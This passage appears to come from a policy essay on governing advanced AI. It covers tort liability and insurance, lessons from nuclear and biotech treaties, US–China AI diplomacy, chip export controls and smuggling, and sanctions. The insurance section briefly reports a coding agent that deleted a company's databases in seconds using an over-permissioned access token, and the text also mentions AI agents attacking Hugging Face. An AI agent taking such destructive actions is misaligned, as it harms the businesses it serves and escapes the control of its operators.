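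A $10 billion award could also bankrupt the firm in the earlier example. Weil therefore wants compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a notice for a talk he gave at Harvard College (2026). But several states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages, so requiring this insurance would also take a change in the law.

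Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. If a filter halved the chance of the smaller accident and left the chance of catastrophe unchanged, the developer's expected punitive damages would fall from $100 million to $50 million. Weil accepts this danger in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and proposes basing the damages largely on how far preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That is sensible, but the jury would also have to guess the size of that reduction.

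Weil also concedes, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability deals badly with catastrophes that come without warning. He does not think courts should hold a developer liable for making its rivals hurry, either. The proposal would work best for accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which did limited damage but suggested that something much worse could happen.

### AI liability law in 2026

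The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made this easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's behaviour.

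Europe's revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, it treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim, so a business in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws.

In the United States, victims mostly depend on ordinary state law. The frontier AI laws of California and New York give them no new right to sue, and public enforcement suits such as California's serve a different purpose from private claims. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI tools that professionals use,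 if the developers published specified information about those tools. Neither bill has become law.

### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Many existing business policies still cover losses from AI, although most do not mention it, according to the law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026). Insurers have begun to remove this "silent" cover. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims, according to the National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from company policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to exclude them.

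Cyber insurers, by contrast, now often promise to cover AI, but the coverage can be small. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. It also describes a coding agent that, with no intruder involved, deleted a company's databases in nine seconds using a valid access token that gave it too many permissions. Insurers usually write cyber policies on the assumption that an intruder caused the loss.

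Insurers fear having to pay many claims at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a one-in-1,000 chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and can plan for it. If all the businesses use one model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays $10 billion that year and nothing in most other years. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

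The developers cannot buy enough cover either. An October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, puts Munich Re's maximum cover for errors by AI models at $50 million. It also says the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Some people in the industry want the government to take on part of the liability.

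David Sacks, a member of the White House task force, suggested that insurers might sometimes deny executives personal liability cover because staff had reported a safety problem internally. This could make executives take such reports seriously, but it could also make them discourage staff from writing any.

Trout proposes compulsory insurance on the nuclear model. A few large developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a ceiling, and would insure through one specialised body, preferably a mutual. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned. Trout argues that a ceiling well above what a developer could pay need not make developers less careful, and so would avoid one fault of the Price-Anderson Act. He has an interest in the idea because he works for a company that insures AI risks.

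The small number of companies makes this difficult. Trout suggests that a ceiling far above $200 billion would add little. If commercial insurers provided $20 billion of that and the six companies that signed the White House Accord shared the rest, each would owe $30 billion. That might bankrupt the weaker ones, so the government would probably become the insurer of last resort. It should then charge developers for that protection in advance.

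### Which developers would take more care

| | Gambler | Sincere optimist | Pressed developer | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | Deters up to the value of the firm | Little effect | Helps if rivals face it too | Works only on assets within a court's reach |
| Compulsory insurance with inspections | Makes it pay in advance | Strong effect | Strong if the insurer can refuse cover | Works only if it wants to operate in the country |
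| Punitive damages for near misses | Deters if it can pay | Little effect before the first near miss | Helps if rivals face them too | Same limit as strict liability |

The advantage of insurance is clearest when a developer sincerely underestimates its risk. If the $10 billion firm believes its chance of causing a disaster is one in a million instead of 1%, it expects to pay only $10,000 and ignores the threat of a lawsuit. An insurer that believed the 1% figure would charge at least $100 million a year for $10 billion of cover, whatever the firm believed. But the insurer's estimate has to be right, and the insurer has hardly more accident data than the developer.

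A developer under pressure to release first may be willing to pay a $100 million premium if being first is worth $500 million. To slow that developer, the insurer would have to be able to delay the release by withholding cover until an inspection was complete. A competing insurer might win the customer by asking fewer questions, which is an argument for Trout's single specialised body.

American courts had jurisdiction over StarLink's owner, which could afford to settle. A foreign military laboratory has no insurer and will ignore a judgment against it, and someone who has downloaded a published model may own nothing worth suing for.

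## Bringing other countries under common rules

No court can make a foreign military laboratory pay for an accident, so a government that fears such an accident has to persuade the state that runs the laboratory to accept common rules. Treaties take years to negotiate. In the meantime, the government must either regulate its own developers first or wait for its main rival to do the same.

### Whether to regulate before a rival does

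Supporters of waiting argue that a national law restrains only the developers who obey it. They say that if the United States slows its own companies and China does not, Chinese models will be as dangerous as before and the United States will have less influence over them. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more.

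Some people see the lack of rules as temporary, because the country that wins the race could later impose rules on everyone else. Abiri (2025) calls this plan "win first, tidy up later" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. AI companies have made similar arguments. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, though in 2026 he called for a slower pace.

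Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies that the plan works only if a lead lasts, regulation slows development a lot, and speed makes the country safer. He doubts all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Research has generally found that environmental rules have small effects on competitiveness. A race without safeguards would also give adversaries better tools for propaganda, cyberattacks and eventually biological weapons.

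His evidence that leads are short seriously weakens the case for winning first and regulating later. But it also supports the case against delay, because a short delay could erase a narrow lead. The comparison with environmental rules is weak, since a carmaker usually has years to redesign an engine and AI developers release new models every few weeks. The argument about safety is the strongest, because some of the danger comes from a country's own developers. For example, an American company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Chinese restraint would not have prevented the attack.

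China also regulates AI. In 2023 it dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, but kept its security assessments and registration. Abiri reads the change as a concession to the AI race. Many of the remaining rules concern political content, so they offer limited protection against a catastrophe.

The choice depends on facts that a government can at least estimate:

| Fact | Favours waiting | Favours regulating first |
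|---|---|---|
| Delay from the rule, compared with the lead | The delay would use up the lead | The delay is much shorter than the lead |
| Time the rival needs to copy a breakthrough | Years | Months |
| Likely source of a disaster | The rival's developers | The country's own developers |
| Rival's response to the rule | It speeds up | It does something similar or does not react |

Suppose each month of a country's lead over a rival is worth $10 billion to it, and a rule would shorten that lead by three months. The rule is worth having if it prevents more than $30 billion of expected harm, which it would do by cutting the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than three percentage points. If the rival adopts the same rule, it prevents more harm and the country loses less of its lead.

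The delay depends on how officials write the rule. If a three-month review comes before release, the developer can train its next model in the meantime, so the total delay stays near three months. If every training run needs a three-month approval and the developer can do nothing useful while it waits, four generations of models would use up a one-year lead. A rule that makes developers protect their model weights from theft may even preserve the lead. A government can therefore adopt security rules and incident reporting at once, whatever its rival does. If a rule would delay developers by months, the government could write it so that the longest waits begin only when the rival accepts similar ones.

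### The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries that did not have it. Their draft offered those countries nothing in return. Several of them could have built a bomb within a few years, and they objected to a permanent division between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without.

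*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes how the superpowers responded. They began revising the treaty's text in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. Article III provides for IAEA inspections, which must not hamper a country's economic development. Article IV commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses. The countries with nuclear weapons also promised to negotiate disarmament but set no date.

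Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three have nuclear weapons. The treaty allows members to withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Historians disagree about how much the offer of technology mattered. One historian cited by Stafford and Trager argues that the United States was not committed to helping members when it signed, and that it also helped some countries outside the treaty. American security guarantees gave allies such as West Germany another reason to do without a bomb. Still, the countries that had to give something up insisted on the two articles, which suggests that the articles mattered to them.

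The offer also carried a risk. Some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes this less likely. In 1974 India tested a bomb with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Most major suppliers then began to help only treaty members, which gave other countries a stronger reason to join.

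### A nuclear convention without penalties

The accident at Chernobyl in 1986 sent radioactive material across Europe and gave governments a reason to care about reactors in other countries. They were still unwilling to let an international agency license or close those reactors. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety relies on peer review instead.

Each member of the Convention on Nuclear Safety writes a report on the safety of its nuclear power plants, normally every three years. Other members read it and send written questions, and officials then discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. The convention requires a regulator separate from any body promoting nuclear power, and it calls for members to shut an unsafe plant as soon as practical if they cannot improve it. It contains no penalties. Some members have skipped meetings or failed to submit reports.

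The lack of penalties made joining easy, and nearly every country with a nuclear power plant is a member. Members that run reactors get useful advice and some reassurance about their neighbours. Peer review helps countries that want to be safe but lack experience, though it is much less useful when a government knows a plant is dangerous but needs the electricity.

The limits of the method became clear after Fukushima. Switzerland proposed a binding amendment requiring that new plants be able to prevent long-term contamination outside the site and that older plants move towards the same standard. The United States and other members opposed it. In 2015 the members instead adopted a declaration with similar aims but no legal force.

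The European Union achieved more by offering membership. To join, Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia had to agree to close Soviet-designed reactors that the EU considered unsafe, and the EU helped pay for the work. The three countries closed eight reactors between 2002 and 2009. Lithuania gave up a plant that had supplied most of its electricity.

### Modified crops and edited babies

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, in force since 2003, lets countries refuse imports of living modified organisms. Before the first shipment of an organism such as modified seed for planting, the exporter must notify the importing country. That country then has 270 days to assess the risks and decide, and silence does not count as consent. It may refuse even if the science is uncertain. The procedure is lighter for modified grain used as food or animal feed. Governments publish their approvals in a shared database,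 and shipments carry a label.

More than 170 countries have joined the protocol. Importers had reason to join because it gave them information and a right to refuse shipments. Several of the largest exporters had the opposite interest, and the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia stayed out, although Brazil, another major exporter, joined. The four that stayed out grow about half of the world's genetically modified crops.

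Their absence from the protocol has a limited effect, because an American company that sells seed to a member country still has to follow that country's import law. But it leaves members and non-members without agreed rules for disputes. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's delays in approving modified crops, a World Trade Organization panel ruled in their favour in 2006 and declined to apply the protocol because the three countries had not joined it.

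No worldwide treaty governs heritable genome editing. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 bans it, but the convention binds only about 30 countries, and Britain and Germany never signed. National laws cover more countries. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found policies on the subject in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it.

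An earlier attempt to ban human cloning shows why broad agreement may still not produce a treaty. Almost nobody defended cloning babies, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against it. The United States and others wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for research as well. The two groups could not compromise, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

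Without a treaty, a developer can look for the most permissive country. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, an American start-up that studies embryo editing, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The company has said it will not go ahead unless its research shows that editing is safe. A short treaty covering only pregnancies from edited embryos would leave developers fewer such countries to choose from, and it should be easier to agree on than one that also covered laboratory research.

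### Trading knowledge for restraint

Stafford and Trager ask when a bargain like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty would hold without anyone to enforce it. In their model, two countries, a leader and a laggard, do AI research. Each discovery brings immediate benefits, and one will eventually lead to transformative AI, which rewards the country that develops it first and harms the other. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both countries.

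A laggard may keep going even when it has no hope of winning. It does so if

*ν* × (*α*/2) × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) > 1 + *λφ*.

Here *ν* is the chance of making a discovery in each period. A discovery yields *α* per period, but the two countries share the benefit once both have it, so the laggard gets half. Each period's benefit is worth *δ* times the previous period's, and *δ*/(1 − *δ*) adds up all future periods. On the right-hand side, 1 is the cost of research and *λφ* is the laggard's expected loss from the accidents it causes. In one of the paper's examples, *ν* = 0.4, *α* = 0.9, *δ* = 0.95 and *λφ* = 0.25. The left-hand side is then about 3.4 and the right-hand side 1.25, so the laggard continues. If *α* were 0.3, the left-hand side would be about 1.1 and the laggard would give up on its own.

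Under the proposed pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both race from then on. The laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, the leader is sure to finish first, and there are fewer accidents because only one country is experimenting.

Whether both sides prefer the pact to racing depends on how many discoveries separate them. In the example, winning is worth 1 per period and the penalty for losing is 4. With a gap of one discovery, the laggard refuses the pact because it has a good chance of overtaking. With a gap of three or more, the leader refuses because it has little to fear from a race. Both sides accept only at a gap of two. If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the leader refuses at every gap. So higher stakes can make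 a bargain easier, because they make a leader more afraid of a close race. But if the everyday benefits of AI are too large, there is no gap at which both sides accept.

Paying the laggard to stop often fails, though it sounds simpler than sharing knowledge. The gap grows while the laggard does no research, and eventually the leader can stop paying without risking a race. The laggard can foresee this, so it will start racing while it still has a chance, and the leader will not agree to pay in the first place. Payments can work when discoveries come slowly. An agreement to share knowledge lasts longer because the laggard stays close enough to threaten to race again.

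This matters for AI because the easiest thing to offer another country is access to a model over the internet. Such access is more like a payment than shared knowledge, because the owner can end it at any time and the country using it may learn little about building a model.

Stafford and Trager also find that some pacts survive secret cheating. A laggard may gain too little from hidden research to make cheating worthwhile if transformative AI is far off or if accidents are likely and costly. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals. Such a pact can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that makes no discoveries for a while may run out of things to share and will look like it is cheating.

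The model has only two countries and assumes that they can measure a discovery and that shared technology is safe. The last assumption is doubtful for AI, where knowledge that improves a harmless product may also bring the dangerous breakthrough closer. Nuclear power has the same problem, as India's bomb showed.

The gap between the United States and China may not suit such an exchange. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead by at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", CBS News reported, which is how a confident leader behaves in the model. If Abiri is right that the gap has almost closed, China may be the one to refuse. Methods for testing AI models are probably the safest knowledge to exchange, because they reduce accidents without doing much to help a laggard catch up. But because they offer a laggard so little help in catching up,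 they are unlikely to persuade it to stop.

### An international body for AI

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most advanced AI. Others have proposed a non-proliferation regime or a single international project.

| Model | Who could build the most capable AI | What other countries would get | Closest precedent |
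|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Any country that accepts inspections and common standards | Help with safety and civilian uses | IAEA |
| Non-proliferation regime | Countries that already have it | Civilian AI, and limits on how the others use theirs | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| International monopoly | One joint organisation | A share of the control and the benefits | US plan for atomic energy, 1946 |

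In *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager conclude that self-regulation fails when a developer gains more from harmful conduct than it loses in reputation, and that national standards weaken when countries compete by relaxing them. For powerful technologies with military uses, they find that only one type of international arrangement has a strong historical record. This arrangement, which they call NPT+, combines a non-proliferation regime with norms on how countries use the technology they have.

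The nuclear non-proliferation regime is a reasonable model because it has worked before, but AI lacks some of the conditions that made it work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and anyone with a seismometer can detect a large explosion. No comparable event shows that a country has dangerous AI. An AI regime would also have to cover published model weights, which any country can download.

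An international AI monopoly would end the race if every country joined. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building its own bomb, rejected the plan. Countries forming an AI monopoly would also have to agree on who gives up what first. The monopoly would also concentrate a great deal of power in one organisation, with no competitor to expose its mistakes.

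An inspection agency is more modest because it only checks promises that countries have already made, but it could still be a useful start. The IAEA existed for eleven years before countries signed the treaty that gave it most of its inspection work. An AI agency could similarly begin by agreeing on tests and training inspectors, so that it would be ready if the United States and China later made a deal.

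### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks reportedly planned for September as the first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump. In September the leaders met again in Washington and announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except in what they call AI.

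Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that neither side explained which incidents would count or what it would tell the other. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that by mid-November, about seven weeks after the announcement, the channel was not yet working and officials were relying on direct contact with one another. The delay is not yet a bad sign, since the hotline between Washington and Moscow took ten weeks to open in 1963.

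The missing definition is more worrying. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted five months after Chernobyl, would be a good model for one. It covers accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, if the release could affect safety in another country. The country where the accident occurs must immediately report what happened, when and where. An AI version could cover any system that has escaped its developer's control and reached computers abroad, and require a report within hours.

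Before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same week, however, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, and nine other countries joined it in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. China's foreign ministry objected to exclusive groupings.

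After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this a major achievement of the trip. But VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The closest Chinese wording is Xi's remark that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from the state news agency Xinhua.

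Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The new understanding covers many more decisions, but neither government has publicly explained what it means. A commander who approves a hundred targets an hour on a machine's advice may not control any of those decisions, despite being involved in each one.

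On 20 November Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content, timing or use. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

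The November meetings produced a spoken understanding on military AI and a promise of guardrails. No public document from them sets out a common test, limits training, grants a right to inspect or defines an incident. The announcement is still a change of direction for Trump, who two months earlier had talked mainly about keeping the American lead. He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A published list of incidents that each side must report would be a better sign of progress there than another statement of principle.

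Any formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and one analyst said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises. He can make an informal agreement on his own, but his successor could drop it just as easily.

### What middle powers could do by themselves

Countries such as Britain, Japan, Canada and Brazil do not lead AI development, but they buy a great deal of AI. Under one plan, these middle powers would agree on common safety tests and allow a company to sell advanced AI in their markets only if its models had passed. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed a related scheme in which an international organisation would certify countries whose rules met a common standard, and members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified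 countries.

Countries have much more influence over companies when they act together. Suppose a company earns $60 billion a year, 3% of it in each of ten countries. The tests would delay a new model by a month, and the model would raise the company's revenue by half, so the delay would cost $2.5 billion. If only one country requires the tests, the company loses less by giving up that market, which is worth $1.8 billion a year. If all ten require them, refusing would cost $18 billion a year, so the company accepts the tests. Companies would also benefit from having to pass one set of tests instead of ten.

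Genetically modified crops provide some evidence that refusing imports can influence foreign producers who depend enough on those sales. In the late 1990s American farmers lost most of their maize sales to the European Union because they grew modified varieties it had not approved. They kept planting those varieties because they sold most of their maize at home. The United States exported about half of its wheat, however, and important foreign buyers said they would refuse modified varieties. In 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a modified wheat it had spent years developing.

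The wording of the condition matters as much as the size of the market. If a company has to pass the tests only before selling in member countries, it can release a model in the United States first and test it later, and the race would continue at the same speed. To slow the race, members would have to require testing before release anywhere and make market access depend on how the company treats all its frontier models, including those it uses only internally. Even then, the plan would not cover military systems, and border officials cannot stop people from downloading published weights.

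The members would also have to be willing to do without the best models for a while. Their own businesses would complain, and the companies facing exclusion would know it. The threat would be more believable if the members agreed on a minimum period of exclusion before any company refused to comply.

Washington's reaction may be the largest obstacle. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, and Abiri describes American pressure on allies to relax their rules. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India depend on the United States for chips and in some cases for defence, and have just signed the supply-chain declaration with it. They would be in a stronger position if they applied the same tests to American and Chinese models and accepted results from any competent laboratory. This would also make the scheme easier to defend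 under trade law, which generally allows safety rules that treat domestic and foreign products alike.

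## Acting against those who stay outside the rules

Some governments and companies stay outside common rules even when joining would benefit them. Other countries can refuse to trade with them or, in extreme cases, sabotage or bomb their facilities. Harsher measures cost more and are more likely to provoke the behaviour they are meant to stop.

### Refusing to sell nuclear equipment

In 1975, the year after India's first nuclear test, seven countries that sold nuclear technology began meeting in London to agree on conditions of sale. They included rivals such as the United States and the Soviet Union. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and keeps two lists. The first covers nuclear items such as reactors and enrichment equipment. Since 1992, a country that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state has had to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear work before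 it can buy these items. The second list, added after inspectors discovered what Iraq had bought, covers industrial goods that can also help make nuclear bombs, such as precision machine tools. The group is not based on a treaty, and each member enforces the lists through its own export laws.

The refusal to sell nuclear fuel and reactors to India made its programme slower and more expensive but did not end it. India had to design its own reactors and find its own uranium, and it still tested more bombs in 1998. By 2008 a fuel shortage was keeping its power stations at about half their capacity. That year the Nuclear Suppliers Group, urged on by the United States, let India buy fuel and reactors for civilian use although it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The exemption made staying in the treaty look less valuable to countries that had given up weapons to join.

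Pakistan got around the suppliers' restrictions by buying centrifuge parts separately from European firms. It used designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands in the 1970s. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya until officials seized a shipment in October 2003, and Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later.

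### Licensed and smuggled AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025 President Trump relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) revealed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that officials had approved more than 879,000. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 879,000 of them could carry out 27 training runs at once, each using 10²⁶ operations and lasting 90 days.

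Few of those chips seem to have arrived. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), Nvidia had delivered no H200s by May, a US official described shipments in July as very few, and the company has since stopped shipments. China was partly responsible, as Mahadik's *Jensen Huang controversy* reports that Chinese regulators blocked H200 imports to protect the country's own chip industry.

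Smuggling has probably supplied more. American prosecutors have brought about six cases, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. In the largest, they accuse people linked to the server maker Super Micro of sending Nvidia-powered machines to China through other Asian countries. The accused allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smuggling was happening, after long denying there was evidence of it.

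A single smuggling ring may have moved enough chips to train a frontier model, but accounts of the Super Micro case differ over its size. GZERO Media gives $510 million, while Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* (2026) describes a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology. Taiwanese authorities valued 74 smuggled servers in another case at roughly $40 million. At that price, and with eight chips to a server, $2.5 billion would buy about 37,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if each chip were as fast as an H100. $510 million would buy about 7,500 chips, which would need more than a year for the same run.

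### Chips for rent

Chinese companies could also use American chips legally by renting them abroad. Export rules covered where a chip went but were unclear about who could use it over the internet. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand moved to data centres in neighbouring countries as controls on China tightened. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

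A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits remote access to advanced chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send these chips to any data centre they know will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

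A customer using 750 chips would need more than a year to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the limit is low enough to matter. A company could still avoid the limit by renting just under that number from each of several data centres. The rule counts centres that share a workload as one, but their operators may not know that a customer is combining them. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the same agency had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and had asked Congress for a law to change that.

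Tracking the chips would help with both smuggling and renting. Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but has opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make such checks compulsory. Reuters reported that Congress might add the bill to the annual defence law in December.

The controls cost American companies sales and give China a reason to build its own chips, though The Straits Times reports that experts still consider the Chinese alternatives slower and more expensive to run. A greater weakness is that the controls depend on a buyer's nationality and not on how carefully the buyer works. They may slow a Chinese AI company down, but they give it no reason to be careful, because it cannot earn better chips by testing its models more thoroughly. Nuclear safeguards do offer such an incentive, since a country can buy reactors by accepting them.

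### Sanctions on Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Sanctions restrict ordinary trade and finance as well as the sale of dangerous goods. The United Nations imposed nearly complete sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and kept them after the war to make Iraq disarm. After the American invasion of 2003, investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Sanctions and inspections had worked, but Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspectors and never convinced his enemies that the weapons were gone.

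Ordinary Iraqis suffered much of the harm from sanctions. A 1999 survey suggested that around half a million more young children had died than expected, but later surveys found no such increase, and researchers concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the figures. Living standards did collapse, while the government earned billions of dollars from smuggled oil.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. UN sanctions began only after that test. Much tougher sanctions in 2016 and 2017 cut the country's official exports by more than 80% in a year, but by then it had an arsenal that its leaders considered essential to their survival. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the country had about 50 warheads. North Korea has also found other income. The FBI blamed it for stealing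 about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025.

Iran's case suggests that sanctions work better when they come with an offer to lift them. Between 2006 and 2013, Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 despite increasingly severe sanctions. It gave up most of its enriched uranium only under the 2015 nuclear agreement, which lifted many of the sanctions in return. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had found Iran in compliance. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits the next year.

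Suppose a government values its weapons programme at 100 and expects sanctions to cost it 200 over the next decade. Stopping the programme is worthwhile only if the government thinks there is more than a 50% chance that sanctions relief will come and last. Heavier sanctions lower that threshold, but a broken promise of relief makes the government less likely to believe the next one.

### From a computer worm to air strikes

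Sabotage can damage a programme without openly starting a war. Stuxnet, a computer worm that journalists traced to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at destructive speeds while operators saw normal readings. Independent analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months. The worm also infected about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran, though it did little harm to most.

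Israel used open force in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that was close to completion. The attack killed ten Iraqis and a French technician. The UN Security Council condemned it unanimously, partly because the reactor was under IAEA safeguards.

The 2025 attack on Iran was much larger. Israel bombed the country for 12 days in June, and the United States struck three main nuclear sites. President Trump said the programme had been obliterated, but an early American intelligence assessment estimated a delay of months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all the enrichment plants that inspectors had been visiting, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN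 nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reports that it brought more strikes on nuclear sites. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites.

But Grossi's inspectors can see very little. They visited Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025, but in the three months to mid-November 2026 Iran let them visit only the Bushehr power station, twice, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). They have lost track of the 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% and about 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The smaller stock matters more because reaching 60% takes more than nine-tenths of the work of making bomb-grade uranium, and a small hidden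 plant could do the rest.

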